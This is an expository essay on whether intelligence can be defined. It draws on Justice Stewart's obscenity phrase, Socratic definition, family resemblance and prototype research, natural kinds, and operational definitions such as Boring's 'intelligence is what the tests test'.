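# Defining intelligence: operational definitions and "I know it when I see it"

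## What does "I know it when I see it" claim about intelligence?

"I know it when I see it" is a phrase from American law that people now use for anything they can identify but cannot define, and intelligence is a common example. Psychologists have been proposing definitions of intelligence for more than a century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have added their own, but none has won general acceptance. Some people conclude that none ever will. Their view, called the recognition view here, is that people identify intelligence by judging individual cases, such as what a child, a crow or a computer program does. Their opponents think a good enough definition exists or could exist, perhaps one tied to a test or written in mathematics.

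### The phrase in court

The phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's one-paragraph opinion in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). An Ohio court had fined Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, for showing *The Lovers*, a French film that the state considered obscene. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, but no opinion explaining why had the support of more than two justices. Stewart read the Court's earlier decisions, chiefly *Roth v. United States* (1957), as allowing criminal punishment only for "hard-core pornography". He declined to define that term, adding that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so". But he wrote "I know it when I see it" and concluded that the film was not hard-core pornography.

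Stewart claimed less than people usually think. He had a rule, that criminal law may reach only hard-core pornography, but he lacked a definition of "hard-core pornography". He also hedged, saying that the Court had been trying to define what "may be indefinable". His judgment that the film was not hard-core pornography was an easy one. Justice Arthur Goldberg, who wrote separately about the same film, readily explained that the love scene was "fragmentary and fleeting" and that the rest of the film told the story of an unhappy marriage. Stewart even had a definition available. A footnote to his paragraph cites a New York case that describes hard-core pornography, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated that description as a definition in *Mishkin v. New York* (1966).

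Stewart also did not think that a judge's reaction was enough by itself. He dissented in *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), when the Court upheld a publisher's five-year prison sentence. He found most of the publisher's material "vulgar and unedifying", but said that nobody should go to prison for offending "a judge's esthetic sensibilities, mine or any other's". Other judges had trouble applying his phrase because it depended on his own judgment. When the Rhode Island Supreme Court (1970) wanted to know what Stewart meant by hard-core pornography, it quoted the 1964 paragraph and then looked in his *Ginzburg* dissent for something more usable.

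By then the whole Court was deciding obscenity cases one at a time. In *Roth* five justices had agreed on a test: whether an average person, applying community standards, would find that the dominant theme of the work appeals to "prurient interest", meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex. They had agreed on this in the abstract, and the agreement broke down when the Court had to judge actual books and films. From *Redrup v. New York* (1967) onward, the Court reversed a conviction whenever at least five justices, each applying his own test, found the material not obscene. It decided 31 cases this way without giving reasons. The justices therefore had to look at the exhibits. UMKC's *Regulation of Obscenity*, a law-school teaching page, reprints a description of the screenings from *The Brethren*, a 1979 book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Scott Armstrong. Clerks shouted Stewart's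 phrase in the dark. Justice John Harlan, who could make out only outlines in his later years, sat a few feet from the screen while a clerk or a colleague told him what was happening.

A majority finally agreed on a definition in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Under its three-part test, a state may ban a work only if:

- the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest;
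- the work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines;
- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Stewart opposed it, joining a dissent by Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Roth* opinion but had now given up on defining obscenity. Brennan explained why at length the same day in another dissent that Stewart joined, in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973). He wrote that the justices had assumed they knew obscenity when they saw it, but were "manifestly unable to describe it in advance" in words that separated protected works from unprotected ones. He argued that the meaning of terms such as "patent offensiveness" shifts with the outlook of whoever applies them, and that a bookseller could not be sure a book was obscene until five justices had said so. Brennan concluded that the state should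 stop trying to suppress obscenity, at least for willing adults. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered for the majority that lawmakers do not need "god-like precision", and that juries sometimes reach different results under any criminal statute.

Burger was right that a definition can be useful without being exact. But the *Miller* test still depends on recognition, since somebody has to look at the work and decide whether it is patently offensive or has serious value. According to the UMKC page, Georgia's highest court soon afterwards upheld a conviction for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge*, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned it in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974).

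Brennan relied heavily on fair notice, the principle that people must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. That argument mostly doesn't apply to psychologists who study intelligence without defining it, because their judgments carry no criminal penalties. His other objection, that the answer depends on who is looking, applies to intelligence as much as to films.

### What counts as a definition

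People who ask for a definition of intelligence might want any of several things, and much of the disagreement arises because they don't say which.

The most demanding kind of definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, which every instance of a concept meets and nothing else meets. The psychologist Walter Bingham defined intelligence as "the ability of an organism to solve new problems", one of about 70 definitions that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. If Bingham's definition is meant to give necessary and sufficient conditions, the word "organism" excludes every computer, so one intelligent machine would refute it.

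An operational definition gives a concept's meaning by the procedure that people use to test or measure it. An example would be: a child's intelligence is her score on a named test, taken under the conditions in the test's manual. (The psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever the tests measure belongs here.)

An ostensive definition teaches a word by pointing to things the word applies to and things it doesn't. To teach "intelligent", a teacher might point to a crow that bends a wire to fish out food as an example, and to a moth that keeps flying into a lamp as a counterexample.

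A working definition is an imprecise definition that someone adopts for a purpose and is prepared to revise. For example, someone who breeds laboratory rats might define intelligence as learning new mazes quickly, then change the definition after finding that the quick rats were following a scent. Bingham's own sentence was probably a working definition, because he introduced it only as the way he would use the term.

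The recognition view most directly rules out the demand for necessary and sufficient conditions, or for any other formula that people must consult before they judge. It is compatible with ostensive definition, which explains a term by pointing to examples or non-examples. Stewart himself gave a minimal definition of this kind, consisting of a single non-example. The view can also allow working definitions and tests, so producing a good test does not refute it. Even if nobody can list necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence, other kinds of definition may still be useful.

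### A century of rival definitions

The best-known evidence for the recognition view is that experts have repeatedly disagreed about how to define intelligence. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists for their definitions and published the replies as a symposium. Lewis Terman, who had adapted Alfred Binet's French intelligence test for American use, answered "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Herbert Woodrow answered "the capacity to acquire capacity". Stephen Colvin thought a person is intelligent to the extent that he has learned, or can learn, to adjust to his environment. Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with about two dozen experts, who did not agree on a definition either. Legg and Hutter open their paper with Sternberg's summary that, viewed narrowly, there are almost as many definitions as experts who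 gave one.

Legg and Hutter's list has 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many differ only in wording, but some contradict each other. Anne Anastasi, an authority on psychological testing, wrote that intelligence is "not a single, unitary ability, but rather a composite of several functions". Arthur Jensen, who spent much of his career on the statistics of test scores, called it "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". Cyril Burt wanted intelligence to be "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and said that in measuring it one tries to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and industry. George Stoddard's definition requires a person to keep up difficult activities under conditions that demand concentration and "a resistance to emotional forces", so a brilliant but lazy child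 would rate lower under his definition than under Burt's.

The AI researchers do not agree among themselves either. Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and Roger Schank wrote that it "means getting better over time". A chess program that beats every human player but never learns from its games has at least some intelligence by Minsky's definition and none by Schank's.

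Legg and Hutter call the belief that intelligence cannot be fully defined too pessimistic, and they argue that many of the definitions, "suitably interpreted", differ only in wording. Three features recur: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these features into a general definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments.

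They have a point about the overlap, and the evidence for it isn't only their own reading of the list. One entry is a statement signed by 52 experts, which describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. That is a lot of agreement for a field known for disagreement. But the statement also includes the words "among other things", so it gives an open list of typical signs of intelligence rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. The claim of overlap also depends heavily on the words "suitably interpreted". It is hard to see what interpretation would reconcile Anastasi with Jensen, who disagree about whether there is one thing to define.

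Some of the conflict may come from people using one name for different things. Hans Eysenck, another psychologist on the list, distinguished three: the biology of the brain that underlies mental ability, how that ability shows in everyday behaviour, and performance on tests. Two researchers could give incompatible definitions because one is defining the biology and the other test performance.

Experts who define intelligence differently may also agree about who or what is intelligent. Anastasi and Jensen might have picked out the same bright children in a classroom. If so, their dispute fits the recognition view rather well, because they would share the judgments and disagree about the theory. We cannot tell from the list whether they would have agreed, since it includes what people wrote about intelligence but not whom or what they would have called intelligent.

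### Four claims in one phrase

Applied to intelligence, the phrase packs together four claims that people rarely separate:

1. People can sort clear cases of intelligence without a definition.
2. No definition captures that sorting.
3. The sorting is reliable.
4. Inquiry into intelligence needs no definition.

Here, a case is clear if competent speakers agree, without consulting a definition, on whether it is an instance of intelligence. A case is borderline if they disagree or hesitate even when they know the facts.

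People's ability to recognise intelligence without a definition doesn't show that no definition exists. English speakers know at once that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, and few of them can say why, yet grammarians have described the pattern. Someone could therefore accept that people recognise intelligence without a definition and still expect a researcher to find one eventually. The long record of failed attempts is some evidence against that expectation, but not much, because each failure rules out only one candidate.

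The claim that such judgments are reliable is partly true by definition. If a clear case is one on which competent speakers agree, then they agree on the clear cases. The claim becomes interesting only when someone extends it to borderline cases or to judges with different backgrounds, or holds that the judges who agree are also right. Brennan thought that judgments in the obscenity cases had been unreliable, and wrote that "almost every case is 'marginal'". But his sample was skewed, because few people take a clear case to the Supreme Court. The justices saw mostly hard cases, and their trouble with those is weak evidence of how well people sort films in general.

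Even if people can recognize something they cannot define, it does not follow that inquiry can do without a definition. In 1973, Brennan and Stewart were willing to assume that judges know obscenity when they see it, and they had come to believe that no formula would capture it. They concluded that without a workable definition, the law should leave willing adults alone. The psychologist James Drever took a milder line on intelligence in his dictionary. He described his colleagues' attempts as definitions of "what is indefinable" and then printed the two that he found "least unsatisfactory".

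Other combinations are just as coherent. A researcher might distrust everyday judgments of intelligence and still begin without a definition, expecting to correct those judgments as the research proceeds. A teacher might completely trust her ability to tell a quick pupil from a slow one, but want a definition, or at least a test, before saying how large the difference is.

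## Can people grasp a concept from examples without a definition?

### Socrates' demand

Socrates was an early opponent of the recognition view. In Plato's dialogues, he asks people who use a word confidently to define it. Cohen's *Socrates on the Definition of Piety* describes one such exchange in the *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for murder. Like Stewart with his film, he feels sure about the individual case. He thinks prosecuting is pious and holding back would be impious. Socrates wonders whether Euthyphro knows enough about piety to be sure of that. Asked to define piety, Euthyphro gives his own prosecution as an example. Socrates rejects this answer because he wants the single feature that makes every pious act pious, which he could then use to judge any disputed act.

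In the *Meno*, Socrates makes a broader demand. When Meno asks whether virtue can be taught, Socrates replies that he cannot know what virtue is like when he does not know what it is. Meno lists the virtues of a man, a woman and a child, and Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. If we made the same demands about intelligence, teachers could not call a pupil intelligent, and psychologists could not ask whether schooling raises intelligence, until they had defined the word.

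The British philosopher Peter Geach attacked this reasoning in a 1966 article on the *Euthyphro* and named it the "Socratic fallacy". He objected to the assumptions that anybody who knows she is using a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use for arriving at a term's meaning (quoted in Wolfsdorf 2004). Geach replied that we "know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use to express them (quoted in Wolfsdorf 2004). He thought that a set of examples could sometimes be more useful than a formal definition, and that people who broadly agree about where a term applies can then look for a criterion.

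Together the two assumptions would make definitions impossible to find. People test a proposed definition by comparing it with cases, and someone who cannot recognise any case beforehand has nothing to compare it with. Socrates tests definitions this way himself. In the *Republic* he rejects the definition of justice as paying back what one owes, because nobody should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad. He expects his listeners to see this, although none of them has defined justice yet.

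Critics of definitions of intelligence argue in the same way. In *Why I ...think intelligence cannot be tested* (Times Higher Education, 2002), the philosopher George Best rejected Howard Gardner's definition of it as the ability to solve problems and fashion products. One of his reasons was that some people show their intelligence by creating problems for everyone else's assumptions. He concluded that attempts to define intelligence are misguided. But his counterexample works only because readers already recognise such people as intelligent, and somebody could use it to write a better definition.

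Prior (1998) defends Plato in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, accepting that Plato puts definition first in the *Meno* but arguing that this is a harmless consequence of his theory of knowledge. In the same dialogue, Socrates distinguishes knowledge from true opinion, and says that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as well as one who knows it. If knowledge in this strict sense requires a definition, the teacher does not *know* that her pupil is intelligent, but she may still be right, which is all the recognition view requires.

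### Games and family resemblance

Geach's argument allows for a definition that nobody has found yet. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had complained in the 1930s about Socrates' contempt for examples, went further in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked readers to look at the things we call games and see whether they have anything in common. Many games are contests, but patience has only one player. Ball games usually have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Some games depend on skill and others on luck. Wittgenstein found overlapping similarities but no common feature, and he compared these similarities to the resemblances in a family, where some members share a build, others an eye colour or a way of walking.

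In *Family Resemblances* (1975), the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis later wrote the idea as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each letter is a feature and each pair is an item. Each item shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature appears in all of them.

Wittgenstein thought that we explain "game" by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are games. He did not regard this as second best. The teacher is not holding back a definition for the pupil to guess, because the teacher has only the examples too. He agreed that we can draw a sharp boundary around games for a special purpose, but people used the word perfectly well before anybody drew one.

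Wittgenstein's argument does not prove that "game" has no definition. He checked a few obvious features, and games might share a less obvious one. The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed in 1978 that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This fits chess, golf and patience rather well, though the child with the ball is a harder case. The pattern AB, BC, CD, DE is also very permissive, since it could continue to YZ, which has nothing in common with AB. Wars have opponents, tactics and winners, as many games do, and family resemblance alone does not explain why we don't count wars as games.

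### Counting what members share

Rosch and Mervis collected data on how people use words, which Wittgenstein had not offered. They took 20 members from each of six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Earlier volunteers had rated on a seven-point scale how well each member fitted their idea of the category. They rated a chair as very typical furniture, for example, and a telephone as very untypical. Rosch and Mervis asked 400 psychology students to list the items' attributes. Each student saw six words, one from each category, and had a minute and a half for each, so 20 students described every item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added an attribute from one item's list to another's if it was plainly true of both.

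Only four of the six categories had an attribute that all 20 members shared, and each of those had just one. Three of those four attributes were useless as definitions because they were also true of many things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit, but also of bread.

Rosch and Mervis next gave each member a score for how much it had in common with the rest. An attribute is worth one point for every member that has it, and a member's score is the total for all its attributes. Suppose that a category has five members and that people list five attributes, A to E:

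| Member's attributes | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 + 3 + 3 | 10 |
| B, C, D | 3 + 3 + 3 | 9 |
| C, D, A | 3 + 3 + 4 | 10 |
| D, A, B | 3 + 4 + 3 | 10 |
| A, E | 4 + 1 | 5 |

Attribute A is worth four points because four members have it. B, C and D are worth three points each, and E is worth one. No attribute belongs to all five members, yet four have nearly equal scores and the fifth scores much lower. The most common attribute alone doesn't determine a member's score, since BCD lacks A and scores 9, while AE has A and scores 5.

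In the real categories, the ranking by score closely matched the ranking by typicality. The correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They hardly changed when Rosch and Mervis repeated the calculation with logarithms, so that each further member with an attribute added less to that attribute's weight.

Rosch and Mervis also offered an explanation for why people believe so firmly in definitions. Students and audiences who heard their results usually insisted that the members of each category must have many attributes in common, even when they could not name one that survived counterexamples. Rosch and Mervis found that the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and 0. People who think of cars, trucks and buses when they hear "vehicle" will feel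 certain that all vehicles share a nature, because those examples do have a lot in common. Similarly, people who feel certain that intelligence has an essence may be thinking of a few typical examples, such as famous physicists.

In another experiment in the same paper, thirty students learned to sort strings of letters into two categories of six. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, but the students saw each string with its letters scrambled. No letter appears in all six strings. An experimenter told the students whether each answer was right, and they continued until they had sorted every string correctly twice in a row. With categories built like this one, they made an average of 2.8 errors on the central strings, which share the most letters with the others, and 5.5 on the outlying ones. After practice, they also sorted the central strings faster, taking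 560 milliseconds compared with 692 for the outlying ones.

So people can learn a category from examples even when no feature is common to all its members. But the students sorted only strings they had already studied, so they might have memorised them. The task was also easier because the two categories had no letters in common, which meant students could sort a string by recognising a single letter. Rosch and Mervis found that when the categories shared letters, students made more errors on the strings that overlapped with the other category, and they could not learn one type of category in the hour available.

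Rosch and Mervis had to decide which 20 things were fruit before they could award points for "you eat it". The attribute scores therefore describe a category that people have already sorted and don't explain how they sorted it, a limit that matters more for the recognition view. Rosch and Mervis were clear that they were not offering a model of the mental process. Their method would also have missed a feature that all fruit shares but that students don't think of in ninety seconds, such as growing from a flower.

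### The intelligent person as a prototype

Ulric Neisser applied these ideas to intelligence in 1979. *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) summarises his view that people call someone intelligent to the extent that she resembles their prototype, an imagined model of an intelligent person. If A in the table stands for solving unfamiliar problems, B for learning quickly, C for speaking well, D for understanding other people and E for remembering dates, then person BCD is a good example of an intelligent person despite being poor at unfamiliar problems. Person AE is a marginal example despite being good at them. Bingham's definition of intelligence as the ability to solve new problems would reverse both judgments.

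Robert Sternberg and three colleagues studied what people's prototypes contain. The work appeared first as Sternberg's technical report *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980) and then as a journal article in 1981. They first asked people who were studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence or of unintelligence. In a second experiment, experts on intelligence and laypeople rated how characteristic each behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person and how important it was for defining intelligence. The laypeople also took an IQ test. In a third experiment, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and rated how intelligent they were.

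Sternberg and his colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together items which people rate in similar ways. The laypeople's ratings produced three groups: practical problem-solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem; verbal ability, such as speaking clearly; and social competence, such as accepting others for what they are and admitting mistakes. The experts' ratings produced similar groups. Laypeople used the same prototype when they judged the fictitious people. People whose self-descriptions were closer to the ideal tended to do better on the IQ test.

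These results partly fill the gap in Legg and Hutter's list of definitions. Experts who cannot agree on a definition largely agree with each other, and with people at railway stations, about how an intelligent person typically behaves. This favours the recognition view. The agreed prototype also conflicts with some of the experts' definitions. For example, Burt's definition excluded moral qualities, but the prototype includes admitting one's mistakes, which seems at least partly moral. However, people who agree about typical behaviour may still disagree about whether a particular person is intelligent, and even judgments they share may be inaccurate.

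Sternberg's 1985 study gives a better idea of how strongly people agree. He asked 97 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics and 17 laypeople to list behaviours of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. Larger groups of 285 professors and 30 laypeople then rated the behaviours from 1 to 9, with the laypeople rating 156 items. He split the raters in each group into halves and compared their intelligence ratings, which gave reliabilities between 0.84 and 0.94. He took this as evidence of considerable agreement within each group.

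Averaging cancels out personal differences, so individuals agree less closely than these figures suggest. The laypeople's reliability was 0.93, but by the standard formula for the reliability of averages, 30 raters would produce that figure even if any two of them correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5 (the range depends on whether Sternberg corrected for halving the group). People's prototypes may therefore differ a good deal even though the average is stable. Fewer than half of the professors returned the rating questionnaire, and Sternberg acknowledged that this might have biased the sample.

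He also warned that the consensus has cultural limits and that people elsewhere have quite different prototypes of intelligence. For example, Sternberg and Kaufman note in *Human Abilities* that other cultures do not always share the Western emphasis on mental speed. These differences are a problem for anyone relying on examples alone. If one community's examples of intelligent people are quick talkers and another's are slow and careful ones, both have learned the word from cases, and more cases will not settle which community is right.

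### Better and worse odd numbers

Psychologists often took graded judgments as a sign that a concept works by family resemblance and has no definition. They argued that people who consider a chair a better example of furniture than a telephone cannot be applying a rule that something either satisfies or fails.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this argument on concepts that do have definitions. They used odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures, alongside sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. An odd number is a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, and no number satisfies this more than another. The subjects nevertheless rated some examples as better than others in all eight categories. Educated adults will say that 400 is a better even number than 798. The subjects were also faster to confirm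 that an example belonged to its category when it was a good example than when it was a poor one, including in the categories with definitions. In a final experiment, new subjects were first asked whether membership was a matter of degree. They said that it was not for odd numbers, but then rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

Graded judgments are therefore poor evidence that a concept lacks a definition. Rosch and Mervis partly anticipated this. They wrote that family resemblance should apply to categories whether or not the members have common features or formal criteria, and one of their experiments supported this. They showed students pictures of chairs, cars and other everyday objects, which have many more attributes common to all members than furniture or vehicles do. The students still graded them by typicality, and the correlation between family resemblance score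 and typicality was 0.81 for chairs and 0.94 for cars. The best evidence against definitions in their paper is the attribute count, because it is at least a direct search for common features.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept might have two parts, a core that determines what belongs to the concept and a procedure for identifying instances quickly. The core of "grandmother", for example, is being the mother of a parent, but people trying to spot a grandmother in a crowd look for grey hair. Quick, articulate speech could similarly be a useful sign of intelligence without being part of its core. Sternberg's surveys cannot rule this out, because he asked which behaviours are characteristic of intelligent people, and an identification procedure would use those behaviours.

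It doesn't follow that intelligence has a core. We know from arithmetic that "odd number" has a definition, and a survey of typicality could not have shown this. Armstrong and her colleagues did not use their results to revive the classical view either, and argued that any theory that builds concepts out of features is too limited to describe how people categorise.

Yes-or-no answers may be better evidence than ratings, since an adult who rates 798 a mediocre even number will still say it is even when asked again. The essay *Concepts Don’t Work That Way* quotes an account of an experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people the same questions about membership two weeks apart. People changed their answers 22% of the time on intermediate items, such as whether an olive is a fruit, but less than 3% of the time on the best examples and the clear non-members.

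Such wavering can have more than one cause. Someone may hesitate over the olive because she has forgotten her botany, but a case is borderline in the sense used here only if she knows the facts and still hesitates. Malt observes that doubts about man-made things tend to arise because the categories have no clear boundary. People who know all about televisions can still wonder whether one is furniture or an electrical appliance. Concepts of natural kinds, such as plants and animals, seem to have something more like a core, even though people often cannot state it.

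A blurred boundary is also compatible with exact measurement. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, uses the example of tallness. There is arguably no precise height at which a person becomes tall, but height itself can be defined. If intelligence were like height, people would disagree about who counts as intelligent, but there might still be a good account of what they were judging.

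Resemblance affects people's judgments even when they have a definition. The textbook chapter *Theories of Concept Representation* describes a 1991 study in which Allen and Brooks taught people a rule for classifying richly detailed items. They then showed them new items that closely resembled old ones but differed in the one property that mattered under the rule. People often ignored the rule and put the new item with its lookalike. This supports the claim that people sort by similarity to examples. It also shows that such sorting can lead to errors, since the rule determined the correct answer in this experiment.

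### Gold and jade

In 1965 the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum pointed out a weakness in Wittgenstein's comparison with families. Members of a family share descent as well as features such as noses and eye colours. Descent makes them relatives whether or not they look alike, so a stranger who looks exactly like one of them is still not a relative. We would never find this common feature by comparing only faces.

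In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that examples can fix what many ordinary words refer to, without a definition. On their account, people can introduce the word "gold" by pointing to some samples and using the word for whatever has the same underlying nature, even if they don't know what that nature is. The samples had therefore fixed what the word refers to long before chemists discovered that gold is the element with atomic number 79.

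On this theory, people used the word "gold" successfully for thousands of years without a definition, as the recognition view would suggest, but scientists could still discover what gold is. People could also be wrong about whether something was gold, however typical it looked. Iron pyrites glitters like gold but isn't gold, and a lump of gold painted black is still gold.

Sometimes scientists find that things with the same name are of more than one kind. Putnam's example was jade. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that carvings Europeans called jade were made of two different minerals. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, and jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. They look similar and are both tough enough to carve finely, so people kept calling both jade. But a chemist who wants to know how jade forms has to study each mineral separately.

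Anastasi and Jensen's dispute over whether intelligence is a composite or a single general factor is partly about whether it resembles jade, which is two minerals, or gold, which is one element. Surveys of people's prototypes of intelligence cannot settle this, just as a survey of jewellers could not have revealed jade's two minerals. In *The Concept of intelligence*, Sternberg (2012) similarly distinguishes the conceptions of intelligence that everyone has from what it actually is, which nobody knows for certain. Linn (1989), in *Intelligence*, calls it both a scientific and a folk concept and thinks this often causes confusion.

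Intelligence might also be more like a weed than a mineral. Gardeners agree fairly well about which plants are weeds, but dandelions and bindweed share no botanical property that roses lack, because a weed is just a plant that gardeners don't want. If people mainly use "intelligent" for the abilities their community admires, a search for a hidden property shared by all the examples would fail for the same reason, and the differences between cultures would be unsurprising.

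Pointing at examples also leaves open what kind of similarity counts. A gold ring is a ring, a yellow thing, a metal and an element, and pointing at it doesn't show which is meant. Chemists settled on composition because it explained so much about how the samples behaved. When somebody points to a bright child as an example of intelligence, the relevant similarity could be a kind of brain or a pattern of successful behaviour that other mechanisms might also produce. A researcher has to choose between these before looking for what the examples share, and if she chooses the kind of brain, nothing without that kind of brain can count as intelligent.

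## What does an operational definition of intelligence settle?

A researcher can choose what to call intelligence by naming a procedure. Two psychologists who disagree about which of a child's qualities make her intelligent can agree to give her a particular test and call her score her intelligence. They will then be discussing the same number, though they may still disagree about what it is useful for.

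### Two kinds of length

The idea that a procedure can supply the whole meaning of a concept comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, studied materials under extreme pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down, so he had to find new ways to measure pressure. Einstein's theory of relativity also troubled him. Physicists had talked for centuries about distant events happening at the same time without saying how to tell whether they did, and Einstein showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving.

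Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded that we mean by a concept "nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. To measure a house plot, someone lays a rod along the edge, marks where it ends, moves the rod up to the mark and repeats this, counting the rod lengths. For Bridgman, these steps fix what "length" means, and there is no further question about what length really is. He treated Newton's "absolute time", which flows evenly whatever else happens, in the same way. Since no possible clock measures it, he thought that talk about it was meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that it does not exist.

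To measure a large estate, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends of it, and calculates the other distances from the angles. She has to assume that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. Bridgman called length measured with a tape tactual and length calculated from sightings optical, and held that strictly they are two concepts and need two names. People use one name because the two procedures have given the same numbers wherever anyone has compared them. He thought this was a good practical reason, but one that might fail some day.

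He had an example in which it does fail. Someone who wants the length of a moving streetcar could climb aboard and lay her rod along the floor, and she would get the same answer as when the car is standing still. Einstein used another procedure, with observers and synchronised clocks along the road. The length is the distance between the two observers who are level with the ends of the car at the same moment. At ordinary speeds nobody could detect a difference between the results, but close to the speed of light the second length is much shorter. Both procedures are sound, so someone who assumed that the car has only one length would waste time asking which answer is correct.

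### What the tests test

Edwin Boring had already made a similar proposal about intelligence. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), he noted that people who repeat a test get much the same score, and that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Children improve until they are about fourteen on average, but mostly keep the same rank among children of their age. Boring proposed that psychologists start by defining intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. His slogan was "Intelligence is what the tests test." He admitted that this definition was narrow and wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence". Less famously, he meant the definition to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend" it.

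The definition would be useless if every test ranked people differently, because the tests would then not measure any single thing. Boring thought correlations showed that they do. An intelligence test is usually a battery of shorter tests, such as arithmetic or verbal relations. He reported that these shorter tests correlate only moderately with each other, while whole batteries correlate more highly. He explained this by supposing that each short test draws partly on a "common factor", which he identified with intelligence, and partly on a special ability of its own. When the tester adds up the scores, the special abilities mostly cancel out.

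Suppose that a person's score on each short test is the sum of the common factor and a special ability, that each of these has a variance of 1, and that the special abilities are unrelated to the common factor and to each other. Any two short tests will then correlate at 0.5. In the total score on a battery of ten, the common factor is counted ten times and contributes a variance of 10² = 100, while the ten special abilities together contribute only 10. Two such batteries with no tests in common will therefore correlate at 100/110, or about 0.91, so psychologists who cannot agree on which ten tests to use would still rank people in nearly the same order.

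Boring also used correlation to extend the definition. A new test could count as a test of intelligence if it correlated with the existing ones, and he refused to call a rat's performance in a maze intelligence until somebody had shown such a connection.

The common factor is an inference, however. Two tests would also correlate if they drew on different but overlapping sets of small skills, with no single ability behind them. In the volume Linn edited, the psychologist John Horn argued for several distinct intelligences that develop differently over a lifetime.

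An operational definition still has advantages. Examiners who would define intelligence differently can follow the same manual and get comparable results. The definition can also calm public alarm. After the First World War, Army testers announced that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, and people worried that the country was childish. Boring replied that the tests showed only the age at which one capacity stops growing, and that in height Americans were "a nation of twenty-year-olds". He was equally unworried that some competent Army surgeons got low scores, because "intelligence" in his narrow sense had never covered the knowledge and skill that surgery requires.

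Claims about test scores can also be wrong. Boring believed that a person's intelligence is largely settled by the age of five. The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys gives later figures in Linn's volume. Scores at five correlated at 0.87 with scores at six, but only 0.67 with scores at fifteen. Squaring 0.67 gives 0.45, so the scores at five account for less than half of the variation at fifteen. Boring had overstated his case, and psychologists could find this out because he had tied his claim to a procedure they could repeat.

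### When the test is the definition

If a test defines a trait, it cannot mismeasure that trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to operational definitions to the philosopher Donald Gillies. Suppose a printer puts the wrong answer to question 12 in a test's official key. If intelligence is the score, then a child who answers question 12 correctly has shown slightly less intelligence than a child who makes the same mistake as the printer. Anybody would say that the key is wrong, but that judgment requires an idea of what the question was for, which the scoring procedure doesn't supply.

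This objection applies less to Boring's article than to his slogan. He defined intelligence as the capacity to do well, so a child with a fever may have more of it than she shows. He also wrote that tests measure intelligence only roughly, which would make no sense if intelligence were nothing more than the measurement.

Another objection is that operational definitions multiply concepts. *Operationism again* traces it to L. J. Russell, who pointed out in 1928 that length by ruler and length by triangulation would become separate concepts. Length by radar would be another. The philosopher Carl Hempel later warned that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature and lose the simple, unified account that scientists wanted. Bridgman accepted this because he thought scientists should demonstrate that two procedures measure the same thing before assuming it.

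Psychologists have more trouble accepting this. A translated test is a new procedure, and so is a revised edition or one with a longer time limit. A school that changed editions could not say whether its pupils had become more intelligent. Bridgman's justification for keeping one name is also weaker for intelligence than for length. The ruler and the surveyor's instrument agree within the error of measurement, but intelligence tests agree less closely on individuals' scores. Even at the correlation of 0.91 in the example above, a person's two IQ scores would differ by about five points on average if both tests use the usual standard deviation of 15.

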